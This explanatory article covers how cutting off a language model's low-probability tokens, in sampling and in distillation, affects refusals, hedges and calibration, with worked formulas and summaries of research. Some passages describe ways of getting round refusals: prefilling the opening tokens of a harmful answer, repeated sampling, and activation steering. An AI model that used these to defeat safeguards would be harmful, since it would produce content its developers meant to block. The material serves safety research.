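# Whether refusals, hedges and rare outputs survive when a language model's low-probability tail is cut off

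## What is cut off, and what it would mean for safe behavior to survive

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a sampling procedure picks one. Current vocabularies hold roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, nearly all of them very unlikely at any given step. Engineers often discard the unlikely tokens, either to keep nonsense out of the text a model writes or to save space when they store a large model's predictions to train a smaller one.

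The discarded tail usually holds a few percent of the probability or less, but it may include some of the behavior people want from a safe model. A model may refuse a dangerous request only some of the time, or add "may" to a medical claim in one reply out of twenty. Whether such behavior survives depends on how its probability is spread over tokens and on the rule used to cut the tail.

### From scores to a chosen token

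The model computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

These probabilities form the next-token distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the distribution stays as the model learned it. A higher temperature flattens it, and a lower one sharpens it. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding, which always chooses that token.

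Temperature leaves every token some chance, however small. Truncation does not. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The kept tokens are the head, all the others are the tail, and the tail's total probability $m$ is the tail mass. Renormalization then rescales the head so that it adds up to one:

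$$\tilde P(v)=\frac{P(v)}{1-m}\ \text{ for tokens in the head, and } 0 \text{ for the rest.}$$

Suppose a vocabulary had only five tokens. The table gives their probabilities under several settings, rounded to two decimals.

| Token | $T=1$, nothing cut | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, $p=0.95$ | $T=2$, nothing cut | $T=0.5$, nothing cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
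| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the conventional order as temperature, then truncation, then renormalization. The order matters because temperature changes how many tokens top-p keeps. At $T=1$, top-p at 0.95 keeps four tokens, because the first three reach only 0.90. At $T=0.5$ the first three reach 0.98, so top-p drops D, and at $T=2$ it keeps all five.

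Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Working with GPT-2, they blamed the incoherence of freely sampled text on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together drawn too often. The risk grows with the length of the text. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail holds 3% of the probability at each of 500 positions, so the chance of never drawing from it is $0.97^{500}$, about one in four million. Holtzman and colleagues also objected to keeping a fixed number $k$ of tokens, because this discards good continuations when many are reasonable and lets in bad ones when only one or two are.

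### Teachers, students and the storage problem

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In its simplest form, the teacher writes replies and the student learns to predict them. Each position in the text gives the student one token to learn from. A token that the teacher gives a 3% probability appears at about three of every hundred such positions, or at none if the teacher's sampling cut it off.

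A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities themselves. The student learns to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's next-token distribution and $p$ is the student's. At each position, $q$ gives information about every token, including those the teacher rarely generates. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities at each position.

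Running the teacher alongside the student during training takes a lot of compute, so many teams run the teacher once over a fixed body of text and save its output. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found that using saved outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher cut the time per training step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds.

Saving every probability is impractical at the scale of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that doing so for one trillion tokens with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 would take 128 petabytes. That vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so the estimate assumes just one byte per probability. Most teams therefore keep only the top $k$ probabilities at each position. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026),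 in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, list published values of $k$ from 10 to 128. They calculate that for the open model Qwen3-8B, saving all the scores takes 303,872 bytes per position and saving the top 256 takes 1,536.

Storage limits force a team to compress the teacher's outputs, but truncation is only one way to do that. The team can instead save the teacher's final hidden state, the internal vector from which its last layer computes every score. Khanbayov and Kurban show that for Qwen3-8B this takes 8,192 bytes and recovers the full distribution exactly. The method requires the teacher's last layer, which the owners of closed models do not share. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) reports that the commercial interfaces to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so anyone distilling through them would have got a truncated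 teacher whatever their storage budget.

Teams also differ on whether to rescale the probabilities they keep. Ryskulov and colleagues stored the top 100 without renormalizing and got nearly the same training loss as with the full distribution. This is weak evidence about safety, because the loss averages over every token of a general instruction dataset, and a change confined to the first words of refusals would barely affect it.

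Truncating a teacher's targets changes what the student learns, but the student still has a full next-token distribution, in which tokens missing from the targets can keep some probability. Truncation at sampling time sets the probability of the discarded tokens to exactly zero but leaves the model's weights alone, so an operator can undo it by changing a setting.

Quantization, which people often discuss alongside these, stores the weights with fewer bits and does not cut off the tail. It changes each weight slightly, which shifts every score a little. The shift matters when there is only a small gap in score between the option a model chooses and the best alternative. The gap is 0.04 between tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so a tiny shift can reverse the greedy choice, but it is about 3.5 between tokens with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Only tests on quantized models can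 show how many refusals depend on a gap as small as 0.04.

### When the first token decides the reply

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with one of only two tokens. The first has probability 0.97 and leads to a refusal, and the second has probability 0.03 and leads to compliance. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95, which here is the first token alone. Renormalization raises that token's probability to 1, so the model always refuses.

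If we swap the numbers so that the model refuses in 3% of replies, the same setting removes those refusals and the model complies every time.

Without truncation, anyone who asks repeatedly can get the minority reply. A reply with a 3% chance per sample has a $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%, chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, and about a 95% chance in a hundred. Truncation thus protects against repeated attempts on prompts where the model nearly always refuses, but it also removes the occasional refusal on prompts where the model nearly always complies, which is a sign that something about the request is doubtful.

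The result depends heavily on the cutoff rule. Top-k with $k$ of 2 or more keeps both tokens and changes nothing here, so storing the teacher's top 100 tokens would preserve this choice for the student. Raising the temperature can also undo the protection from top-p. At $T=2$, the probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 become 0.85 and 0.15, so top-p at 0.95 keeps both tokens, and the chance of at least one compliant reply in ten rises to about 80%. The cutoff is also abrupt. Top-p at 0.95 removes a compliant opening with a probability of 0.049 but keeps one with a probability of 0.051.

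An average refusal rate can hide these effects. If ninety of a hundred harmful prompts have a refusal probability of 0.97 and the other ten have 0.03, untruncated sampling gives an average refusal rate of 87.6%, and top-p at 0.95 gives 90%. The average improves slightly, but the ten prompts now get a harmful reply every time.

"Survival" can mean that the usual reply to each prompt stays the same or, more strictly, that each behavior keeps its frequency. Truncation at sampling time mostly preserves the usual reply, which may be enough for an operator. The stricter standard matters for hedges (wording that signals uncertainty, such as "may" or "I am not sure") and for calibration, the match between a model's stated or assigned probability and how often it is right. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.96 and is right 96% of the time, top-p at 0.95 raises that probability to 1, but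 the answer is still wrong 4% of the time.

### How much of a refusal lies in its opening

The assumption that the opening settles the reply was nearly true of the chat models of a few years ago. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two of these models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

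Qi and colleagues then took the base versions of these models, which had had no safety training, and forced each reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, and lacked only the tendency to start one. Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained and base models token by token along harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence between them was much larger over the first few tokens than later. The opening tokens can also lead a safety-trained model to give a harmful reply. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases.

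Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of a reply. Training corrects a model most where its predictions are poor, and once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the following words a high probability. The mathematical argument assumes that these later probabilities are close to 1. In the Llama models they measured, typical values were nearer 0.5, so the argument holds only loosely.

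Real first-token probabilities can come close to the invented 0.97. In tests with the toolkit *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B Instruct gave the token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the leading token, "Here", got 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that "I" opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

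The head of the distribution also seems to carry most of the signal. Kainan and Zychlinski trained a simple classifier to sort about 3,000 chats into harmful requests, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation from the first token's probabilities alone. Using only the top 20 tokens, it was right about 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 98% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The chats were labeled by the kind of request, not the model's reply, so the test shows that the head separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is slightly weaker than showing that it predicts refusal.

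In distillation, a small $k$ will nearly always include the refusing token where refusal is the usual reply. But if a 300-token refusal depends on its first three tokens, a loss that weights all positions equally gives those three 1% of the weight, so a student can imitate its teacher well on average and still get those tokens wrong.

Training affects how shallow refusal is. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which cut the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as much as standard training did. Still, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, found that a few greedily chosen tokens usually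 show whether a refusal is under way, even though sampling at high temperature loses some of those refusals.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, fit this picture less well. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, this estimate stayed high during the thinking and dropped sharply just before the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in one such model by altering its internal activations. They succeeded in 39% of cases with the chain of thought held fixed and in 70% with it removed, so the written reasoning helped sustain the refusal. In such models, cutting a token from the middle of the reasoning might matter as much as cutting one from the start of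 the answer.

### Rare tokens and rare replies

Truncation acts on tokens, while safety concerns whole replies, and a rare reply need not contain a single rare token. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it. The probability of a behavior such as refusing is the sum over all the replies that count as that behavior, as in the formula that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses for refusals:

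$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y\in S}\ \prod_{t} P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $S$ is a list of refusal wordings, among them "I cannot", "No," and "It is not ethical".

A fairly common behavior can consist of uncommon tokens, because its probability is the sum over all the ways to express it. Suppose two compliant opening tokens have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.40, and four refusing ones have 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02. The model refuses 12% of the time. Top-p at 0.90 keeps the two compliant tokens and the first refusing one, so refusals drop to about 4%. If a single refusing token had the whole 12%, top-p would keep all three tokens and refusals would stay at 12%. Top-p can reduce hedges in the same way, since English has many ways to express doubt and they can come anywhere in a sentence.

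Multiplying token probabilities can make a reply very improbable even when truncation would keep every token. A reply of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million. Each token ranks first or second at its position, so top-k keeps the reply for any $k$ of 2 or more, and top-p keeps it at any of the usual settings. A reply with one token of probability 0.001 and all the others nearly certain is about a thousand times more common, but top-p at 0.95 will nearly always remove it.

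Renormalization makes the one-in-a-million reply more likely. If truncation removes a tail mass of 0.05 at each of the twenty positions, the probability of each kept token rises by a factor of $1/0.95$, and the probability of the whole reply rises by a factor of about 2.8. Truncation would therefore make a harmful answer composed of individually ordinary words more frequent and eliminate a warning that depends on one unusual word.

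## Storing only the teacher's most likely tokens: the Samsung pre-training experiments

Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung measured how truncating a teacher's stored probabilities affects the student in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, which some later papers cite as Zaidi et al. They used a 3-billion-parameter teacher to train 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, and varied how many of the teacher's top probabilities each student received. For comparison, they trained one student on the text alone and another on the teacher's full distribution.

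With $k$ below 25, the students predicted text worse than the student trained without a teacher, and their loss came close to that of full distillation only when $k$ reached about 300. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar effect for students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters. Keeping the top 128 tokens of a 32,768-token vocabulary raised the loss on held-out text by 0.11 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and top-p truncation at 0.9 raised it by 0.13. An increase of 0.11 means that the student typically gives the actual next token a probability about 10% lower.

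These experiments show how truncated targets affect a student's probabilities in general, but not whether refusals survive, because students at this stage only continue text and have had no safety training.

### Why the student becomes overconfident

Let $q_v$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$, $p_v$ the student's probability, $z_v$ the student's score and $m$ the teacher's tail mass. The top-k loss is the usual KL divergence with the tail terms left out:

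$$L=\sum_{v\in\text{head}} q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

The stored probabilities keep their original values, so they add up to $1-m$. The student's probabilities still come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which means that raising one token's score lowers the probability of every other token:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_u}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf 1[u=v]-p_v$$

Here $\mathbf 1[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $-q_u$ and adding up over the head gives the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change each score:

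$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}(1-m)\,p_v-q_v & \text{for tokens in the head}\\ (1-m)\,p_v & \text{for tokens in the tail}\end{cases}$$

Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, derive the same formula and credit Ryskulov and colleagues with an earlier derivation.

Training moves each score against its gradient. With the teacher's full distribution, the gradient is $p_v-q_v$ for every token, so the scores stop changing once the student matches the teacher. A tail token's gradient under the top-k loss stays positive as long as the token has any probability, so training keeps lowering its score. The head tokens' probabilities settle at $q_v/(1-m)$, the renormalized probabilities used in top-k sampling. A student that minimized this loss perfectly would therefore behave like the teacher under permanent top-k sampling.

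If a student already matches the teacher exactly on the previous section's five-token vocabulary, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, full distillation leaves it unchanged. With $k=3$, the kept mass is 0.90 and the gradients are −0.050, −0.025, −0.015, +0.063 and +0.027, so the next training step moves probability from D and E to A, B and C. The loss falls from zero for the perfect copy to $0.9\log 0.9$, about −0.095, for a student with no tail, whereas a true KL divergence cannot go below zero. A team that watched only this training loss would therefore judge the overconfident student to be better.

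Real students do not give every tail token a probability of zero. If they did, their loss on ordinary text would be infinite, since text regularly contains tokens outside the teacher's top 128. The measured increase was only 0.11 nats, so much of the tail must survive in some form. It survives because the student has limited capacity, each token is in the head at some positions and in the tail at others, and the downward push weakens as a token's probability shrinks.

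The effect on a refusal depends on whether the refusing token is among the stored tokens. The top-k loss multiplies the target for every stored token by the same factor, $1/(1-m)$, so if a refusing and a complying token are both stored, the ratio between their targets stays the same. If the refusing token ranks 80th and the team stored only 50, each training pass over that position teaches the student to make the token less likely.

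### Measuring the overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard for neural networks. To compute it, a researcher takes the model's most probable token at each position, sorts the positions into $B$ bins by the probability of that token, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

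$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 80% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 0.50 and gets 48% right. Its expected calibration error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.02$, or 6.8%.

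Anshumann and colleagues found a calibration error of 10.6% at $k=3$, 2.2% at $k=50$ and 0.7% with the full distribution. The formula counts gaps in either direction, so these figures alone do not show that the students were overconfident, but overconfidence does follow from the gradient. If the teacher is calibrated and gives its top token a probability of $q_1$, a fully trained top-k student gives that token $q_1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the tail mass, but the token is correct only a fraction $q_1$ of the time. With $q_1=0.5$, a tail mass of 0.175 would produce a gap of 10.6 points, and one of 0.042 a gap of 2.2 points.

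Even at $k=50$, the student's error was three times that of full distillation. This error is in the probabilities of single tokens. It does not measure whether a student also says "I am certain" too often, which later experiments on worded uncertainty address.

### Putting the missing probability back

Anshumann and colleagues considered several ways to repair the top-k target. The simplest is label smoothing, which spreads the missing probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The targets then add up to one, and the head tokens keep their original probabilities, but every tail token gets the same target. With a tail mass of 0.05 and a vocabulary of 128,000, that target is about 0.0000004, whether the token is a sensible alternative that the teacher gave a probability of 0.01 or a fragment of an unrelated language.

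Another repair adds a single imaginary token, the ghost token, to stand for the whole tail. Its probability is $m$ for the teacher and $m'$ for the student, where $m'$ is the total that the student gives to the same tail tokens. The loss gains one term:

$$L_{\text{ghost}}=\sum_{v\in\text{head}} q_v\log\frac{q_v}{p_v}+m\log\frac{m}{m'}$$

This restores the correct gradient, $p_v-q_v$, for every token in the head.

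For a tail token, the gradient is $p_v\,(m'-m)/m'$, so training lowers the token's score if the student's total tail mass $m'$ is larger than the teacher's $m$, and raises it if $m'$ is smaller. Training therefore matches the total tail mass to the teacher's, but the loss contains no information about which tail tokens the teacher preferred.

Another option gives the missing probability, $m$, to the true token, the one that comes next in the training text. This restores some information about the tail, because tail tokens sometimes come next. If the text follows the teacher's probabilities, a tail token $v$ comes next with probability $q_v$ and then receives $m$, so its average target is $m\,q_v$. When $m$ is 0.10, each tail token receives on average a tenth of the probability the teacher gave it. The tail tokens keep their correct proportions to one another, but their total probability is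 too small.

For each repair, the table gives the probabilities that a student with unlimited capacity and training would reach on the five-token example with $k=3$.

| Target | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| Top 3 only | 0.556 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Ghost token | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.100 in total for D and E | |
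| Leftover to the true token | 0.550 | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Random sampling, on average | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.030 |

### Drawing the stored tokens at random

Anshumann and colleagues recommend the method in the last row. They draw $n$ tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, with repeats allowed, rather than keeping the most probable ones, and store how often each token came up. If token $v$ came up $n_v$ times, its target is $\hat q_v=n_v/n$.

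Suppose $n=2$. Token E has a probability of 0.03, so it comes up twice with probability $0.03^2=0.0009$, which gives it a target of 1. It comes up exactly once with probability $2\times0.03\times0.97=0.0582$, which gives it a target of 0.5. Otherwise its target is 0. The average target is $0.0009+0.5\times0.0582=0.03$, which is the teacher's probability.

The same holds for every token and any number of draws. Because the targets always add up to one, the gradient is $p_v-\hat q_v$. Its average is $p_v-q_v$, the gradient of full distillation, so it is an unbiased estimate. A team can also draw from another distribution $r$ if it weights each drawn token by $q_v/r_v$ and $r$ gives every token some chance. Top-k storage gives tokens outside the top k no chance of being drawn, so no weighting can recover them.

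Ordinary training on text that the teacher wrote is the case $n=1$, so its targets are also right on average. This helps explain how top-k distillation with a small $k$ could do worse than training with no teacher. Top-k targets carry more information per position but repeat the same error at every position.

With 12 stored tokens per position, random sampling performed about as well as full distillation, whereas top-k needed around 300 to come close. Anshumann and colleagues also measured the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from the full distribution, which was 4° for random sampling and 48° for the top 50 tokens. A small step that is 48° off gives about two-thirds of the improvement of a step of the same length along the full gradient ($\cos 48°\approx0.67$), and one that is 4° off gives over 99%. The difference probably arises because random errors at separate positions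 largely cancel when training averages over many of them, while the top-k errors all point the same way. Random sampling also stayed competitive with full distillation when the team used an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 3-billion-parameter student, and it added less than 10% overhead to ordinary training.

The correction for how likely each token was to be drawn is essential. Ghita and Desai drew $k$ different tokens at random without it and saw no consistent advantage over keeping the top $k$. Their estimate was biased because each token could count only once, however probable it was. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its noise, partly through stratified sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly over the distribution.

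An unbiased estimate can still miss a rare behavior. If a token that begins a refusal has probability 0.0001 in some unusual kind of request, and the corpus contains 200 such requests, then fifty draws at that position in each request give 10,000 draws. The token should come up once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it never does. If it is drawn once, its target at that position is 0.02, which is 200 times the teacher's probability. Random sampling therefore preserves rare tokens much less reliably in rare situations than in situations that recur thousands of times.

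### Giving the tail more weight

Even the full KL divergence pays little attention to the tail. Dasgupta, Cohn and Baldwin (2026), in *Don't Ignore the Tail*, start from an exact way of splitting it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=L_{\text{ghost}}+m\,D_{\text{tail}}$$

The first part is the ghost-token loss. In the second, $D_{\text{tail}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's tails after each is rescaled to sum to one. It is weighted by the tail mass, so at a position where the tail holds 1% of the probability, ranking the tail tokens in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

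Their tail-weighted divergence replaces $m$ with a larger weight:

$$L_{\text{tail-weighted}}=L_{\text{ghost}}+\beta\,\frac{m}{\bar m}\,D_{\text{tail}}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average tail mass over the text sequence and $\beta$ is a setting, usually 2. If the average tail mass is 0.05, the tail part counts 40 times as much as in the ordinary loss. Dasgupta and colleagues found that multiplying by a fixed $\beta$ without dividing by $\bar m$ made training fail to converge.

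The gradient for head tokens does not change. For a tail token it becomes

$$p_v-q_v+\Bigl(\frac{\beta}{\bar m}-1\Bigr)\Bigl(p_v\frac{m}{m'}-q_v\Bigr)$$

Both parts are zero when the student matches the teacher, so the best possible student is the same as before. The new weight only affects which errors a small student corrects first. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that it also raises the student's total tail mass when that is too low. Their formula gives this claim limited support, because the added part sums to zero over the tail and $D_{\text{tail}}$ does not depend on the tail's total probability. The extra weight does clearly improve the proportions within the tail.

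The Samsung researchers trained students on about 2 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. They measured calibration with the metric from *Full-ECE* (2024), which covers every token's probability, not just the top one's. For example, about 3% of all tokens given a probability near 3% should turn out to be the next token. Lower values of the metric mean better calibration.

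| Teacher and student | Benchmark average, ordinary KL | Benchmark average, tail-weighted ($k=10$) | Full-ECE, ordinary KL | Full-ECE, tail-weighted ($k=10$) | Full-ECE, tail-weighted ($k=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.8B to 1.1B | 49.1 | 50.3 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B to 1.2B | 44.9 | 46.3 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 45.8 | 47.0 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.04 |

The benchmark gains were small but appeared for all three teachers. Calibration was best at $k=1$, where every token except the teacher's top one counts as tail and gets the extra weight.

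The effect on mathematics was larger and less consistent. After further distillation on worked solutions, a student based on Llama 2 7B solved 56.0% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K benchmark with $k=1$, compared with 50.5% with the ordinary loss. The smaller TinyLlama's score rose from 30.8% to 36.8% with $k=1$ but fell to 28.2% with $k=20$.

The method needs the teacher's probability for every token, so it doesn't help a team that can store only a few. It also provides no evidence about refusal. The headline measures in both *Sparse Logit Sampling* and *Don't Ignore the Tail* are loss, calibration and benchmark scores, and the appendices of the latter contain no safety test. For the experiments in the table, Dasgupta and colleagues deliberately chose teachers without instruction tuning, the stage at which models usually learn to refuse.

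### When fifteen tokens seem to be enough

Ghita and Desai of NVIDIA got a much more favorable result for small $k$. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on about 536,000 chats with written-out reasoning, keeping from 15 to all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. They tested the students on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 knowledge and reasoning questions. Over three runs each, the students averaged 47.7% when trained on 15 tokens and 47.4% when trained on the full distribution.

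Several differences from the Samsung experiments help to explain this. The teacher found this text highly predictable, with its top 15 tokens holding at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions. Web text is less predictable. On a web-style corpus, Dasgupta and colleagues found that their teachers' top token differed from the actual next token 39% to 46% of the time. Ghita and Desai also rescaled both models' probabilities over the kept tokens. This removes the constant pressure to lower the tail's probability but creates a different problem, which the next section covers.

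Their test was also less sensitive to the tail. The students answered by greedy decoding, so a change in probabilities affected their answers only if it changed the top token. The student was already a finished model before distillation, and all the distilled students, including those that saw the full distribution, scored below it on MMLU-Pro. Equal scores therefore show that truncation did little damage, but are weaker evidence of how much the students learned from 15 tokens. The KL divergence from the teacher's full distribution did grow at the smallest values of $k$.

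In early runs, students trained on small heads often failed to produce the tag that Qwen3 models use to end their reasoning and begin the answer, so they never finished reasoning. Ghita and Desai then stored the opening and closing tags at every position, whatever their rank, which made the failure less common but did not eliminate it. They saw it again when they distilled NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano into a 9-billion-parameter version. With 131 stored tokens, the student stayed within 0.4 points of full distillation. With 26 or 13, it did not produce the closing tag, and they could not score it.

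This is the closest these experiments come to a safety-relevant loss. The closing tag is improbable at nearly every position in a chain of thought, yet the answer depends on it, much as a refusal can depend on its opening token. Ghita and Desai noticed the problem because it made the benchmark unusable. MMLU-Pro contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a student that had lost a rare refusal could have scored just as well.

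## When the kept probabilities are rescaled: a student's tail is left free to drift

Khanbayov and Kurban proved that rescaling both models' probabilities over the kept tokens does not account for the missing probability. The rescaled loss does not depend on how much probability the student gives the tail, so that amount can change during training without penalty. Many teams rescale this way, as Ghita and Desai did, and assume that doing so accounts for the missing probability.

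As before, $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $p$ the student's, and $m$ and $m'$ are their tail masses. The renormalized loss is

$$L_{\text{renorm}}=\sum_{v\in\text{head}}\tilde q_v\log\frac{\tilde q_v}{\tilde p_v},\qquad \tilde q_v=\frac{q_v}{1-m},\quad \tilde p_v=\frac{p_v}{1-m'}$$

The ratio between two of the student's probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, $p_v/p_u=e^{z_v-z_u}$. Rescaling the kept probabilities preserves their ratios but discards their total. If every kept score falls by the same amount and the tail's scores don't change, probability moves from the head to the tail, but each $\tilde p_v$ and the loss stay the same.

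Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate this with a vocabulary of twelve tokens, four of which are kept. The student starts as a perfect copy of the teacher, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 on the kept tokens and a total of 0.20 on the other eight. Subtracting $\ln 6$ from the student's scores for the kept tokens makes them six times less likely relative to the tail. Their probabilities fall to 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the tail mass triples to 0.60. The renormalized loss is zero before and after the change, while the full KL divergence rises from zero to 0.335 nats.

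Greedy decoding might not reveal the change, because the top token may well stay the same, but sampling would. If the eight tail tokens share their probability equally, each rises from 0.025 to 0.075 and becomes more likely than the third and fourth kept tokens. Top-k sampling with $k=4$ would then drop two of the teacher's four most likely tokens.

### What the gradient leaves out

The gradient of the renormalized loss is $\tilde p_v-\tilde q_v$ for a token in the head and zero for a token in the tail. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that, for a loss common in on-policy distillation, the tail scores likewise get no gradient and the gradients on the head scores sum to zero, so they only shift weight among the kept tokens.

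A student computes each token's score by taking the dot product of its hidden state $h$, a list of a few thousand numbers, with a fixed output vector for that token. The renormalized loss depends only on $k-1$ score differences, so at most $k-1$ independent directions of change in $h$ can affect it. If $h$ has 2,048 numbers and $k=64$, there are at least 1,985 independent directions in which $h$ can change without changing the loss.

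Khanbayov and Kurban checked this at 256 positions with Qwen3-8B as teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as student. The loss gradient's component in the blind directions was about $10^{-15}$ of the whole, which is rounding error. The student's tail mass did vary in those directions, which accounted for 32% of the length of the tail mass's gradient at $k=64$, 17% at $k=256$ and 0.3% at $k=1024$.

The exact difference between full and truncated training is

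$$\nabla_h\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\nabla_h L_{\text{renorm}}+\bigl(m\,\Delta^q-m'\,\Delta^p\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta^q$ is the average output vector of the head minus that of the tail, both weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and $\Delta^p$ is the same difference weighted by the student's. The term in brackets depends on how much probability each model gives the tail and on which tail tokens receive it. Truncated training never computes this term, which is small where both models put nearly all their probability on the kept tokens and can be large where many continuations are plausible.

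Other weight changes move the tail, and the missing gradient only means that the loss does not move it back. These changes are constant because the same weights serve every position. Sharing weights also limits the result about blind directions. Those directions differ between positions, and with 2,048 numbers and $k=64$, none remains blind at every position once training covers about 33 positions. The equation above is a stronger reason for concern because it still holds when summed over any number of positions.

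### Which way each loss pushes the tail

The unrenormalized loss of the previous section pushes the student's tail toward zero. That loss uses the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. On-policy methods often use the reverse KL divergence, $\sum_v p_v\log(p_v/q_v)$, which weights it by the student's. Without rescaling, a truncated reverse KL has the opposite effect. If the student has the right ratios in the head, the loss reduces to

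$$(1-m')\log\frac{1-m'}{1-m}$$

which is smallest when $1-m'=(1-m)/e$. *ResOPD* (2026) points out that even a teacher with almost no tail therefore leads to an ideal student with about $1-1/e$, or 63%, of its probability in the tail.

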